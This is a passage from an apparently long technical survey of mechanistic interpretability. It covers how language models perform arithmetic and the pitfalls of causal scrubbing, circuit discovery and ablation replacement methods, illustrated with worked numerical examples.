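The third step could use trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which turn addition into rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the model, so the central step remains a conjecture.

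The 86% in the table measures how the model represents a number, not how much of its addition the Clock algorithm explains. An experiment on GPT-J's neurons comes closer to measuring the latter. About 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of prompts right when the others were fixed at their averages. Replacing the inputs to those neurons' activation functions with values from a helix-based formula gave roughly 75% of the performance with the real values. If that ratio holds at the same number of neurons, the model would get about 60% of prompts right with the formula's values. The study doesn't report a remainder in nats.

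The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b had less effect on the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the model may use an ensemble of algorithms that includes the Clock algorithm.

### Two paths for 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path combined approximate sizes to get a value near 92. The other handled the last digits, using a feature that responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. If the approximate value is accurate to within 5, the only possible answer ending in 5 is 95.

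GPT-J's mistakes fit a similar division between size and last digit. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. These answers had the correct last digit and were wrong only in size. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the answers that were 10 too low came from failing to carry a 1. They found no significant link and concluded that the fault was more likely in converting the helix to an answer.

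### Do the arithmetic accounts conflict?

The three accounts partly describe the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron with input from the T = 10 circle will respond most strongly to numbers with a particular last digit. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a digit-pattern heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would treat it as part of the Clock algorithm. It could also contribute to the last-digit path that Lindsey and colleagues describe. Similarly, a neuron that uses the T = 100 circle could look like a range heuristic.

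Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a language model that adds numbers on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 in parallel, with each circle providing part of the answer. For 6 + 8, the period-5 circle gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the period-10 circle gives 14 mod 10, also 4. These three circles determine only the last digit, so the model needs other information to choose 14 rather than 4 or 24. Goodfire steered the model along the circles to test whether they affect its answers. The steering made the signals many times stronger than normal, so the experiment may not reflect how much the circles matter in ordinary use.

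Still, researchers disagree about whether the neurons' patterns form one procedure. Nikankin and colleagues argue that circular features are only part of the mechanism. One of their subtraction neurons responds to results divisible by 8, a pattern that circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 don't explain in any simple way. The experiments also used different numbers, up to 300 for addition and subtraction in the heuristics study but only up to 99 for sums in the helix study. GPT-J appears to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that researchers still lack a unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

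Comparing the two descriptions directly would require replacing the same neurons with the values each description predicts, then measuring the loss on the same sums. How the model splits numbers into tokens would also matter. All the models in the heuristics and helix studies read each tested number as a single token, but other models read one digit at a time. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) found that a one-layer model trained on multi-digit addition handles the digits in separate parallel streams, with different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits.

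### Modular addition as the clean case

Small networks trained on modular addition show that a network can learn a compact algorithm. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, such as 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported that they had fully reverse-engineered transformers trained on this task. They confirmed the algorithm by analysing the weights and activations, and by ablating parts of the network's calculation that correspond to particular frequencies.

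*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps, for a few frequencies ω that the network has learned:

1. Convert a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and do the same for b.
2. Use trigonometric identities to calculate cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)).
3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(ω(a + b − c)), and add the scores across frequencies.

The score for each frequency is 1 at the correct answer, where a + b − c is a multiple of p. One frequency barely separates this answer from the others. With p = 113, two wrong answers always score 0.998. These two answers differ between frequencies, so adding the scores from several frequencies puts the correct answer clearly ahead. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks Nanda and colleagues studied used three to eight frequencies.

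Even these networks combine two mechanisms for part of their training, because they memorise the training examples first and still hold those answers while they develop the general algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised part as noise that hampers the general algorithm until later training removes it. While both mechanisms are present, the trigonometric hypothesis should leave a positive remainder on the training examples, where memorisation helps. On new examples the remainder could be negative, because scrambling the memorised part would remove a source of errors.

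A compact explanation of one network may not apply to another trained on the same task. Later researchers found a different method, the Pizza algorithm, and showed that training settings affect which method a network learns. One-layer MLPs used all ⌊p/2⌋ available frequencies, far more than one-layer transformers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proposes that these solutions share a more general algorithm, but a hypothesis at that level is less specific about what each component does.

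### When an algorithm looks like a collection of rules

Researchers can mistake one algorithm for many unrelated parts, as happened with modular multiplication. Earlier analyses found that networks trained on this task used every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this result came from using the wrong mathematical basis. In a basis suited to multiplication, the network's representations are sparse and its neurons fall into clear groups.

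The network turns multiplication into addition, much as logarithms do. With p = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, after taking remainders on division by 7. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, their product is 3⁹. The remainders repeat every six powers, so 3⁹ is equivalent to 3³, which is 6. Multiplying 4 by 5 directly gives 20, which also leaves a remainder of 6. A researcher who looked only at how neurons respond to the original numbers would see no simple pattern.

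The same could be true of some heuristic neurons in language models. A long list of rules is evidence that researchers have not found a shorter description in the units they chose, but one may exist in other units.

### The Othello model

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello from the list of previous moves. Researchers can recover the board state from its activations with a linear probe, but this does not establish that the model has learned the rules as a coherent procedure.

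*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found that the model appears to calculate the board state using many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. The researchers could not rule out that the model also uses a single concise algorithm, but their best guess was that it does not.

In the discussion of that report, one commenter argued that a collection of heuristics may be close to the best solution for this architecture. An ordinary program can run one short rule in a loop over every square, but a transformer has no such loop and may need a separate copy of the rule for each position. A short program may therefore take as many weights as a long list of local rules. Commenters also suggested that longer training might produce a general algorithm, as it does in modular addition, but they had no experiment to settle this.

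### Hypotheses that switch between algorithms

If a network uses different methods on different inputs, the hypothesis can too. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and asked what it had calculated by each layer. It might already have added the first two numbers, or it might still be storing all three separately.

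They tested each possibility by replacing part of the network's activations on one sum with the matching activations from another. Suppose the original sum is 2 + 3 + 4 and the other is 5 + 1 + 9. If the replaced part contains the total of the first two numbers, the network should calculate 6 + 4 and answer 10. The score is the share of replacements that produce the predicted answer.

In the early layers, the three numbers were separate, and by the last layer the network had the full total. In the layers between, no informative hypothesis was fully accurate, so the researchers assigned each input to whichever hypothesis worked for it. Inputs that fitted none went to a trivial hypothesis, which specifies no intermediate steps and so can't fail.

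There is a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, the share of inputs with a non-trivial explanation. Combining hypotheses helped most clearly on a second task, logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When the researchers required every swap to succeed, individual hypotheses covered at most about half of the inputs, while combined ones covered 75% or 88%. When they required only 80% of swaps to succeed, even individual hypotheses covered every input.

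*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used an earlier version of the idea, searching for the largest set of inputs on which a single hypothesis passed every swap. Pîslar and colleagues considered this too strict, because one failed swap between two inputs keeps them out of the same set.

### Can enough rules explain anything?

One objection is that a hypothesis with enough rules can fit any behaviour. There are 1,000 possible addition problems with three whole numbers from 1 to 10, and a list of 1,000 rules, one per problem, would cover them all without explaining how the network adds.

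Switching hypotheses are also tested less, because Pîslar and colleagues score swaps only between inputs assigned to the same hypothesis. If groups of 70%, 20% and 5% of the inputs each had their own hypothesis, about 53% of randomly chosen pairs would fall within a group, and the rest would go untested. The same swap results are used to form the groups and to score them, so some of the gain in coverage could come from fitting swaps that succeeded by chance.

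The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found are far from a complete lookup table, since two operands from 0 to 300 give 90,601 possible additions, or about 28 for each of the 3,200 neurons. But their classification allows many rules, including 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, each of which can apply to either operand or to the result, and hundreds of ranges and digit patterns. A neuron with random activity would rarely match a narrow rule on 60% of its prompts, so the matches are unlikely to be pure chance. However, with so many rules available, a neuron that follows some other regular pattern could still match one of them.

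Researchers can guard against this by stating in advance which inputs each rule covers, then testing the rule on inputs they did not use to choose the rules. For example, such a test could disprove the claim that GPT-2 adds the first two numbers early whenever the first is 3 or less. Researchers could not test a list of the inputs on which that description happened to work in this way, because the list makes no prediction about other inputs.

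## How a wrong hypothesis can recover most of the loss

A hypothesis can recover nearly all of the loss and still be wrong about what the network does. Causal scrubbing checks only the prediction that the permitted swaps will leave average performance unchanged. One of the method's developers pointed out in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* that false hypotheses can yield true predictions.

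### Features that usually agree

Suppose a component detects people's names, but a researcher believes it detects capitalised words. If the capitalised words in the dataset are exactly the names, both hypotheses permit the same swaps and get the same score. Redwood Research lists this among the method's limitations and adds that a strong but imperfect correlation also hides most of the mistake.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each feature is present in half of the inputs and the two agree on a share q of them. The test replaces the component's activation with one from another input that has the same value for the wrong feature. The new activation then has the right value for the true feature with probability q² + (1 − q)², compared with one half for a random swap. If the loss rises in proportion to the share of wrong activations,

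share of the component's benefit recovered = (2q − 1)²

The wrong hypothesis recovers 81% of the loss when the features agree on 95% of inputs, and 96% when they agree on 99%. A researcher could attribute the missing 4% to small omissions. Testing on sentences with lowercase names would reveal the error, but more data of the same kind would not.

A hypothesis can also pass because it is too coarse to specify which algorithm the network uses. If a researcher proposes only that part of a network sorts a list, the hypothesis passes whether the network uses quicksort or mergesort. A hypothesis that assigned the steps of mergesort to separate components could fail if the network used quicksort. *Practical Pitfalls* warns that researchers easily overlook this problem when one algorithm seems the obvious way to do a task. Two implementations that agree on the whole test set may behave very differently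 on other inputs.

### Omitted components that were doing harm

On data where a heuristic always works, components that suppress it, as the negative name movers may do, only raise the loss. Leaving them out of a circuit then makes the circuit look better, which can hide other omissions.

For example, suppose a heuristic lowers the loss by 1.0 nat, a second mechanism lowers it by another 0.3, and suppressing components raise it by 0.3. Together they lower the loss by 1.0 nat. If we test a hypothesis that includes only the heuristic by scrambling everything else, the loss still falls by 1.0 nat. The hypothesis leaves no loss unexplained, even though it omits two mechanisms. Something similar may have happened with the indirect object circuit, which came closer to the model's average without its negative and backup name movers. Testing on data where the heuristic sometimes misfires would help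 expose the omission, because the suppressing components lower the loss there.

### Errors that cancel in the average

*Practical Pitfalls* tested causal scrubbing on small hand-built programs whose workings were known. The method did well on a program that always added four digits correctly. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses about the order of the additions. Correct hypotheses had a scrubbed squared error of 0, and the error was higher for hypotheses that got more of the steps wrong. Shuffling the labels gave an error of 68.2.

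The test did badly on programs that made mistakes. In one example, the program should return the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It returns the first bit instead, so it is wrong half the time. Under the false hypothesis, it returns the second bit. The test therefore keeps the second bit and randomises the first, which makes the output random and still wrong half the time. The measured loss was 0.51, compared with 0.50 for the original program. Shuffled labels also gave 0.50, which left no loss to recover, so the percentage of loss recovered is meaningless here.

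The other example does better than chance. A program adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis gives it no role. Swapping it has three possible results:

| Effect of the swap on the last number | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

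The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, on a scale where shuffled labels have an error of 6. This result depends on the choice of loss, since the average squared error would rise from 4 to 6 and expose the mistake. It also depends on the program's own error. Without the offset, the average error would rise from 0 to 1, because no swap can improve an answer that is already right. Language models have a positive loss on almost every token of ordinary text, so this kind of cancellation is nearly always possible.

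Comparing losses input by input exposes the wrong hypothesis in both examples. In the second example, the average error falls from 2 to 1 on lists that end in 1 and rises from 2 to 3 on lists that end in −1. *Practical Pitfalls* recommends this comparison and notes that Redwood's researchers had also started to look at individual samples.

A reader of Redwood's appendix proposed going further and comparing the scrubbed network's outputs with the original outputs. The authors replied that this doesn't fully solve the problem either, and gave the example of a network that computes

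f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

A circuit with just one of the positive terms matches the network on every input, but it omits two components that cancel each other. Completeness tests don't detect them either, because removing the circuit from the network leaves sin(x) − sin(x), which is zero, as if the circuit were complete. The stricter version that Wang and colleagues used gives the same result because it removes only components in the circuit. Ablating the negative term alone would reveal it, because the network's output would double to 2 sin(x).

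Redwood Research still preferred average loss because it doesn't require a hypothesis to explain the network's random errors. But average loss can't reveal a mechanism that has no net effect on the test data, even though that mechanism may help or harm the network on other data.

### Information that enters through the swaps

The most striking failure is one in which a false hypothesis makes the network much better than it was. In an example from Redwood Research, a model receives a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled code that the model can't compute. It may also answer "I don't know". The score depends on whether the game is in EASY or HARD mode, which are equally common:

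| Mode | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

Since each guess has a 50% chance of being right, guessing earns an average of 0.5 in EASY mode and −5 in HARD mode. The best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and abstain in HARD mode, for an average of (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

Under the false hypothesis, the model outputs its guess in EASY mode but the correct answer in HARD mode. The test replaces each input with a random one for which the hypothesis predicts the same output, and uses the model's real answer to the replacement.

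1. Take a HARD input whose correct answer is 1. The replacement is equally likely to be another HARD input with the correct answer 1 or an EASY input on which the model guesses 1.
2. The model abstains on the HARD replacement and scores 0. On the EASY replacement it answers 1, which is correct for the original input and scores 10. The average for HARD inputs is therefore 5.
3. Take an EASY input on which the model guesses 1. Half of the replacements are EASY inputs on which it also guesses 1, so it still earns 0.5 on average. The other half are HARD inputs, on which it abstains. The average for EASY inputs is 0.25.
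4. The overall average is (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times the real model's score.

The test used the correct answer to choose a replacement, so the replacement gave the model that answer even though the model had learned nothing about hashes. The three-rule network in the previous section benefited from the same leak. Its swaps matched inputs by their answers, so they helped on inputs for which it had no rule.

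A researcher would notice a score ten times too high. A smaller leak is more dangerous because it can offset the loss from mechanisms the hypothesis omits. In this example, the hypothesis could also omit mechanisms worth 2.375 points and appear to explain the performance exactly. Researchers could guard against this by checking separately that the network can compute each feature used to match inputs. Sampling related errors independently, as in the example of two features on one neuron, can inflate a hypothesis's score in the same way.

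Redwood Research doesn't expect any efficient test to reject every false hypothesis, and suspects the problem is computationally intractable. It treats a passing score as an argument that later evidence can overturn. It also proposes letting an adversary add whatever detail changes the score most, which a later section covers.

### Thousands of valid explanations for one small network

The hypotheses in the examples so far are plainly false. Drawing a conclusion is harder when several incompatible hypotheses all pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check almost every candidate hypothesis.

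Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible sub-network with everything else removed and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

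They also worked in the other direction, starting from two formulas for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. For each candidate location, they swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 locations that passed every swap, including at least one for each formula.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelling. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

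The totals may overstate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if the only difference is one extra connection that changes nothing. Most networks of interest also do far more than compute one logic gate. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, but argue that someone would have to show why it disappears. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate in their experiments. They also discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it is good enough to predict and control the network.

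### Two circuits with 4% of their edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They trained an on-off switch for every edge to find a small circuit that did the task by itself and whose removal made the rest of the network fail. Then they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. They set all edges outside the circuit to zero.

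On indirect object identification, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them. On the other tasks, pairs of circuits with accuracies of 91% to 100% shared 5% to 11% of their edges. In 20 searches on indirect object identification, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

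Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible combinations of edges. If edges contribute roughly additively to the answer, many different sets will have nearly the same total. Even 30 edges can form 155 million sets of 15, and GPT-2's graph has over 32,000 edges. As long as the right name leads by a clear margin, small differences between the totals don't change the answer.

Their results don't fully support their conclusion that the network contains several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads that respond only to damage. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, close to chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 edges it shares with the first circuit are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the network is switched off. In either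 case, the two circuits don't work as independent mechanisms in the intact network.

The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits also point to a shared core, since 20 random sets of edges, each the size of one of these circuits, would almost never share even one edge. Those 11 edges alone got over 90% of prompts right. A circuit of three edges got 86.7% right. It runs from the input through the first MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from there to the output.

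Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers. In the three-edge circuit it receives no information for its queries or keys, so it must attend equally to every position. If it still lowers the score of each name it attends to, it will lower the repeated name's score about twice as much, and the other name will score higher. The circuit would then be counting names, whereas the heads in the account by Wang and colleagues use attention to select the right name. A circuit can therefore reach the right answer by a method that the full network may not rely on.

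How much the circuits vary also depends on how strict the criterion is. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained only to choose the right name with circuits trained to match the full model's probabilities for every token. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% for the first kind and 34% for the second, so some of the variety comes from testing only which of two names is more likely.

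### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

A hypothesis about what a network computes needs a mapping between the network's activations and the variables of an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of such mappings. Roughly, an algorithm is a valid abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Because the variable doesn't have to match particular neurons, researchers may transform a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between two inputs, and transform the result back.

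Usually this transformation is a rotation, but the definition doesn't require that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible transformation is allowed, almost any algorithm that solves a task fits almost any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that every layer retains enough information to identify the input and that, at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output. The idea behind the result is as follows:

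1. Since the activations identify the input, the transformation can work out the value of every variable in the algorithm and store each one in its own coordinates.
2. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates with those from another input.
3. The reverse transformation finds an activation that makes the rest of the network produce whatever answer the algorithm predicts.

A network can pass the test because the transformation performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues showed this in practice with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. They tested an algorithm for the indirect object task with a single variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible transformation, every model passed essentially all the swaps on held-out data when its weights were still random. The largest model also passed at every stage of training,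 although it only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once this model was fully trained.

One could reply that the proof only shows that a suitable transformation exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting, with no guarantee that researchers could learn the transformation from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. One of the algorithms they tested on a simpler task stayed at about 50% even with a flexible transformation, which they attribute to the transformation's limited capacity. But the method also succeeded on held-out sentences with random models, so testing on similar new data isn't a sufficient safeguard.

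Another reply is to restrict the transformations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the dispute as being about which operations on a network should count as evidence. It adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, which suggests that allowing only linear transformations might lose little. But small recurrent networks do have such representations, so the restriction is still an assumption about how networks store information.

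*Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even linear transformations can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable in the hypothesis. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations failed on the more demanding tasks, but allowing more general linear maps increased the risk of such false pathways. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm respond identically to every matching intervention, this doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

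Causal scrubbing normally swaps whole activations without learning a transformation, so it avoids the most direct form of this problem. But the method also lets researchers rewrite the network in any way that preserves its output. Redwood Research acknowledges that they could even replace the network with a lookup table, and that the method isn't designed to exclude such uninformative rewrites.

### True hypotheses with large remainders

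A hypothesis can also score badly because it is incomplete. Suppose a component detects names and provides all of a network's 1.0-nat advantage over the baseline. The mistaken hypothesis that it detects capitalised words leaves 0.04 nats unexplained if the two features agree on 99% of inputs. In another network with the same total advantage, a researcher correctly describes a mechanism worth 0.4 nats but doesn't describe the rest, which leaves 0.6 nats unexplained, 15 times as much. In a real example, the textbook account of induction heads recovered only 35% of the loss, but later refinements kept its main pathways and added others.

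Researchers have disagreed about how to treat such scores. One commenter on the original causal scrubbing post worried that the method was too strict a test for calling something a circuit. The developer quoted at the start of this section disagreed, arguing that anyone who proposes a structure for a network should expect the network's performance to survive the swaps that structure permits. That is right if the researcher claims to have explained the whole behaviour. But a large unexplained loss doesn't contradict the weaker claim that a mechanism exists and contributes to the behaviour.

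Low scores still influenced the direction of research. In a later review of the post, a Redwood Research author wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. He thought others had been slow to adopt the method partly because it made their explanations look bad, and he thought that judgment was fair. Another researcher replied that the published account of modular addition had held up quite well under his own version of the test.

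Ranking hypotheses by how much loss they leave unexplained also favors vague ones. For the parenthesis classifier, the first part of Redwood's hypothesis recovered 93% of the loss on its own, while all three parts together recovered 72%. Some of the added detail must be wrong or incomplete, but a researcher who chose the highest score would discard all of it, including whatever was correct.

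## Loss created by the replacement method

The loss after an ablation depends on both the component researchers remove and the value they replace it with. A replacement value can cause errors in later components, and the resulting increase in loss counts as unexplained even if the missing information contributed very little to the model's performance.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, in which the network loses information it would have used, from spoofing, in which the replacement gives later components false information. In the paper's example, a classifier has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the classifier lost that information, it should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. Replacing the component's activation with its activation from the other input instead makes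 the classifier certain of the wrong label, so its loss is infinite.

Spoofing can also give later components a combination of signals that never occurs in normal use. Training has not shaped how the network responds to such combinations, so its output may be incoherent.

### What each method puts in

| Method | Replacement | Claim it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | The network does as well with no output from the component | Zero may be far from the component's normal values, and it also removes constant output that later components rely on |
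| Mean ablation | The average activation over a dataset | The network doesn't need the variation in the component's output | The component may never take its average value |
| Resampling | The activation from another input | The network does as well when the component responds to the wrong input | The activation carries specific, false information |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest loss | Some fixed value can replace the component on this data | A fitted constant may bring mechanisms into use that the network normally leaves idle |

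Many circuit studies resample activations from a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. This makes contradictory signals less likely, because the two prompts share most of their words. But the replacement then depends on the original input, so it can retain information that the ablation was meant to remove.

Two toy networks show how much the choice of replacement method matters. Each has one variable, a, with two equally likely values. The table gives the average squared difference between the ablated and original networks' outputs.

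| Method | Output is a (9 or 11) | Output is a² (a is −3 or 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 101 | 81 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 81 |
| Resampling | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal ablation | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, the best fixed value is 10, which is always wrong by 1. Zero ablation has a mean squared error of (81 + 121)/2 = 101, so 100 of the 101 points come from choosing zero instead of 10. Resampling has twice the optimal error, because half of the swaps change nothing and the other half are wrong by 2.

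The second network's output is 9 whatever the sign of a, so a carries no information relevant to the output. Resampling therefore gives no loss, which is the correct result. Replacing a with its mean of 0, a value a never takes, changes the output from 9 to 0. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when later computation is linear and the loss is squared error. The first network meets both conditions, but language models generally meet neither.

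### Redwood's case against zeros and averages

Redwood Research gives three reasons for preferring resampling. The first is that replacing activations with zeros or averages can push a network into states it doesn't normally reach, as in the second toy network.

Replacement methods can also move the measured performance in either direction. Suppose a component has no bearing on a task, but mean ablation, which sets the component to its average, happens to raise the network's numerical answers. If those answers were already too high, mean ablation worsens the score and makes the component look useful, but if they were too low, it improves the score.

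The third is that replacing an activation with a constant removes variation the network may depend on. Redwood gives an example, which it calls somewhat unrealistic, of a network trained with dropout that has three modules, M1, M2 and M3. The network normally uses M1 and M2, but if dropout switches off M2, it uses M3 instead and performs almost as well. If M2's average output is zero, both zero and mean ablation trigger the switch to M3, so M2 seems to do nothing. Resampling gives M2 a plausible but wrong activation, so the network keeps using it and performs significantly worse.

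Li and Janson draw nearly the opposite conclusion about networks trained with dropout. Such a network has learned to treat zero as a sign that a component carries no information, so they consider zero ablation an accurate measure of what the network loses without that component. By their definition, the extra damage from resampling M2 is spoofing. The two views are compatible because the network uses M2 but can function without it.

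Redwood's first objection also applies to resampling to some extent. According to Li and Janson, the activations inside a network nearly determine one another, so replacing almost any one of them creates a combination that the network would not produce, even if each activation is normal by itself.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* considers Redwood's objections and still uses mean ablation, arguing that it doesn't hurt faithfulness too badly. It reports that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than patching in activations from other prompts. This is probably because matched prompts share much of their information and patching leaves it in place, so the circuit doesn't need the components that supply it.

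### The best constant

Li and Janson propose a replacement that keeps spoofing as low as possible while removing all information about the input:

optimal constant = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, original output)

L is the loss, which is KL divergence in most of their experiments. They usually start from the component's average activation and adjust it by gradient descent.

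No method that chooses its replacement without regard to the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. Resampling, for example, uses many different values, and its expected loss is the average of what each would give as a constant, which can't be lower than the loss of the best one. Since the best constant gives the network no information about the input, Li and Janson attribute any loss above this minimum to spoofing.

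The figures are for the median component among all 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, measured on indirect object identification.

| Method | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss | Share attributed to spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Mean ablation | 33.0% | 67.0% |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 82.3% |

By this definition, most of the loss under all three common methods came from misleading replacement values. The true share could be higher, because even the best constant may mislead the network. If a component always sends a strong, specific signal, there may be no neutral value to replace it with.

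The methods agree more on which components matter than on how much they matter. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from matched prompts. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. A study could therefore identify roughly the right components and still greatly overstate how much worse the network performs without them.

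The same effect appears when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit. With 1,000 edges, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 88% less loss than the best under resampling, 62% less than under mean ablation and 32% less than with matched prompts. The searches optimised circuits separately for each method, so the circuits could also differ in which edges they included.

Optimal ablation made the published, hand-built circuits look much better. On indirect object identification, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the published one. Under the other methods, smaller circuits had 84% to 85% less loss than the published circuit. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the older methods penalise good circuits. But the constants that optimal ablation fits might also make up for something the circuit lacks.

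The paper also acknowledges that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms the network had not been using for the task. It considers this unlikely for complex tasks, because a network would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. But other researchers found backup heads and alternative circuits in GPT-2 on this same task, which makes the problem harder to dismiss. A low loss under optimal ablation shows that the remaining components can do the task when suitable constants replace the ablated ones, but it doesn't show that they do the task alone in normal use.

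### How far published scores moved

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much circuit scores depend on such choices. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. The studies differed, for example, in whether they replaced whole components or single edges and whether they accounted for token positions.

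Wang and colleagues had reported that their indirect object circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. They replaced whole components with averages and took account of the token positions at which each head works. Miller and colleagues varied the procedure:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled activations instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole components |
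| Ablate at every token position instead of those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the average activations from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages for separate prompts | Substantially higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that ablates edges at specific token positions best represents the original hypothesis, and its median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in their circuit after seeing such scores, and might have chosen different edges.

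The last row of the table involves no change to the network. Suppose the intact model's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong name by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's differences are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average difference by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the ratios for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 138%.

Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive to the replacement method. The Docstring circuit, which completes Python function documentation in a small four-layer model, did significantly better with averages than with resampled activations when the researchers ablated edges. In the task for the Sports Players circuit, Pythia 2.8B has to name which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing every component with its average gave an accuracy of about 33%, as expected from guessing. Using activations from a matched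 prompt instead gave 0%, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% with these replacements.

This is a clear case of spoofing, since a network that had only lost information would do no worse than guessing. It doesn't refute the original Sports Players study, which aimed to find where the model recalls facts and did not claim to have found the full circuit.

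### Later results

More recent studies also find that scores depend on the replacement method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit, and tests the circuits with activations from corrupted prompts. When the researchers used average activations instead, Docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits in the original models that still scored well under other replacements generally kept most of the network. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the replacement method increases with the number of ablated edges.

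*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to low-resource languages, finds that faithfulness varies more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In Llama-3B, one comparison set of heads had the highest faithfulness on several languages when the researchers set all other heads to zero, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit. According to the paper, a high score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy or the removal of heads that interfered with the task.

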